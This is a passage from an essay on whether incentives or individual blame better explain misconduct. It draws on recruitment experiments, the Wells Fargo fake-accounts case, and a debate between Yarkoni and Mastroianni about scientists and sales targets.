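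Some evidence suggests that incentives affect who takes part. *What brings your subjects to the lab?* reports an experiment in which researchers used different invitations to recruit people for laboratory studies. About a year later, those whose invitations had emphasised money were less willing to do an unpaid survey and marginally less altruistic. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) found that payments especially attracted people who had difficulty learning what they were agreeing to, and who were therefore more likely to be disappointed. A larger reward may thus attract people who understand the job less well, even if they are honest.

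But the claim is too strong as a general rule. The Zambian career posters also attracted applicants who cared less about others, yet the health workers the panels chose did more for their communities. Incentives also change the behaviour of people already in the job. The same Indian teachers came to school more often once their count went back to zero. To separate the two effects, the bank could compare each agent with her own earlier record, as Lazear did with Safelite's fitters.

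Mastroianni advises finding people who already want what you want and giving them enough money to carry on. One reader replied that this is itself an incentive. Mastroianni could answer that he uses money to support people's motives rather than replace them. However, an employer with thousands of jobs to fill can't always find enough such people, and would still need a rule for paying everyone else.

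Another of Yarkoni's commenters accepted that incentives are no excuse, but thought it pointless to expect a whole society to behave better just because it should. The commenter argued that large groups rarely change unless their circumstances do. This doesn't contradict Yarkoni's judgement of individuals. A psychiatrist can deserve blame even if blaming him would not change what the next psychiatrist does. Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of employees, many of whom had done wrong, and the fake accounts continued.

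Yarkoni and Rohin disagree about what to do next. Yarkoni thinks that complaining about incentives achieves nothing, because every scientist already knows they are bad, and may make matters worse by reminding people how powerful the incentives are. Rohin replied that nobody can fix a problem until people openly agree that it exists. Both could be right about different complaints. Mentioning incentives to end an awkward conversation changes nothing, but showing a funder that its scoring guidelines give no credit for sharing data identifies a rule the funder could rewrite.

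Blame can work when it is reliable enough to act as a penalty. One member of the forum suggested that scientists should keep their own work in the top 40% for quality and criticise anyone in the bottom 20%. If colleagues did this consistently, a careless paper would somewhat damage its author's reputation, and the standard would rise as the worst work improved. But this works by changing incentives, and it requires colleagues who can recognise bad work and are willing to say so.

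Mastroianni's sorting argument gives a designer another reason to change the rule. If sales targets drive honest bankers out, a bank that recruits more of them will lose them too. In the example above, if the bank hired only honest people but kept its targets, the branch would still have 20 dishonest bankers after three years, because none of them leave. If it dropped the targets, honest bankers would have less reason to leave, and it could remove dishonest ones by dismissing those it caught opening fake accounts.
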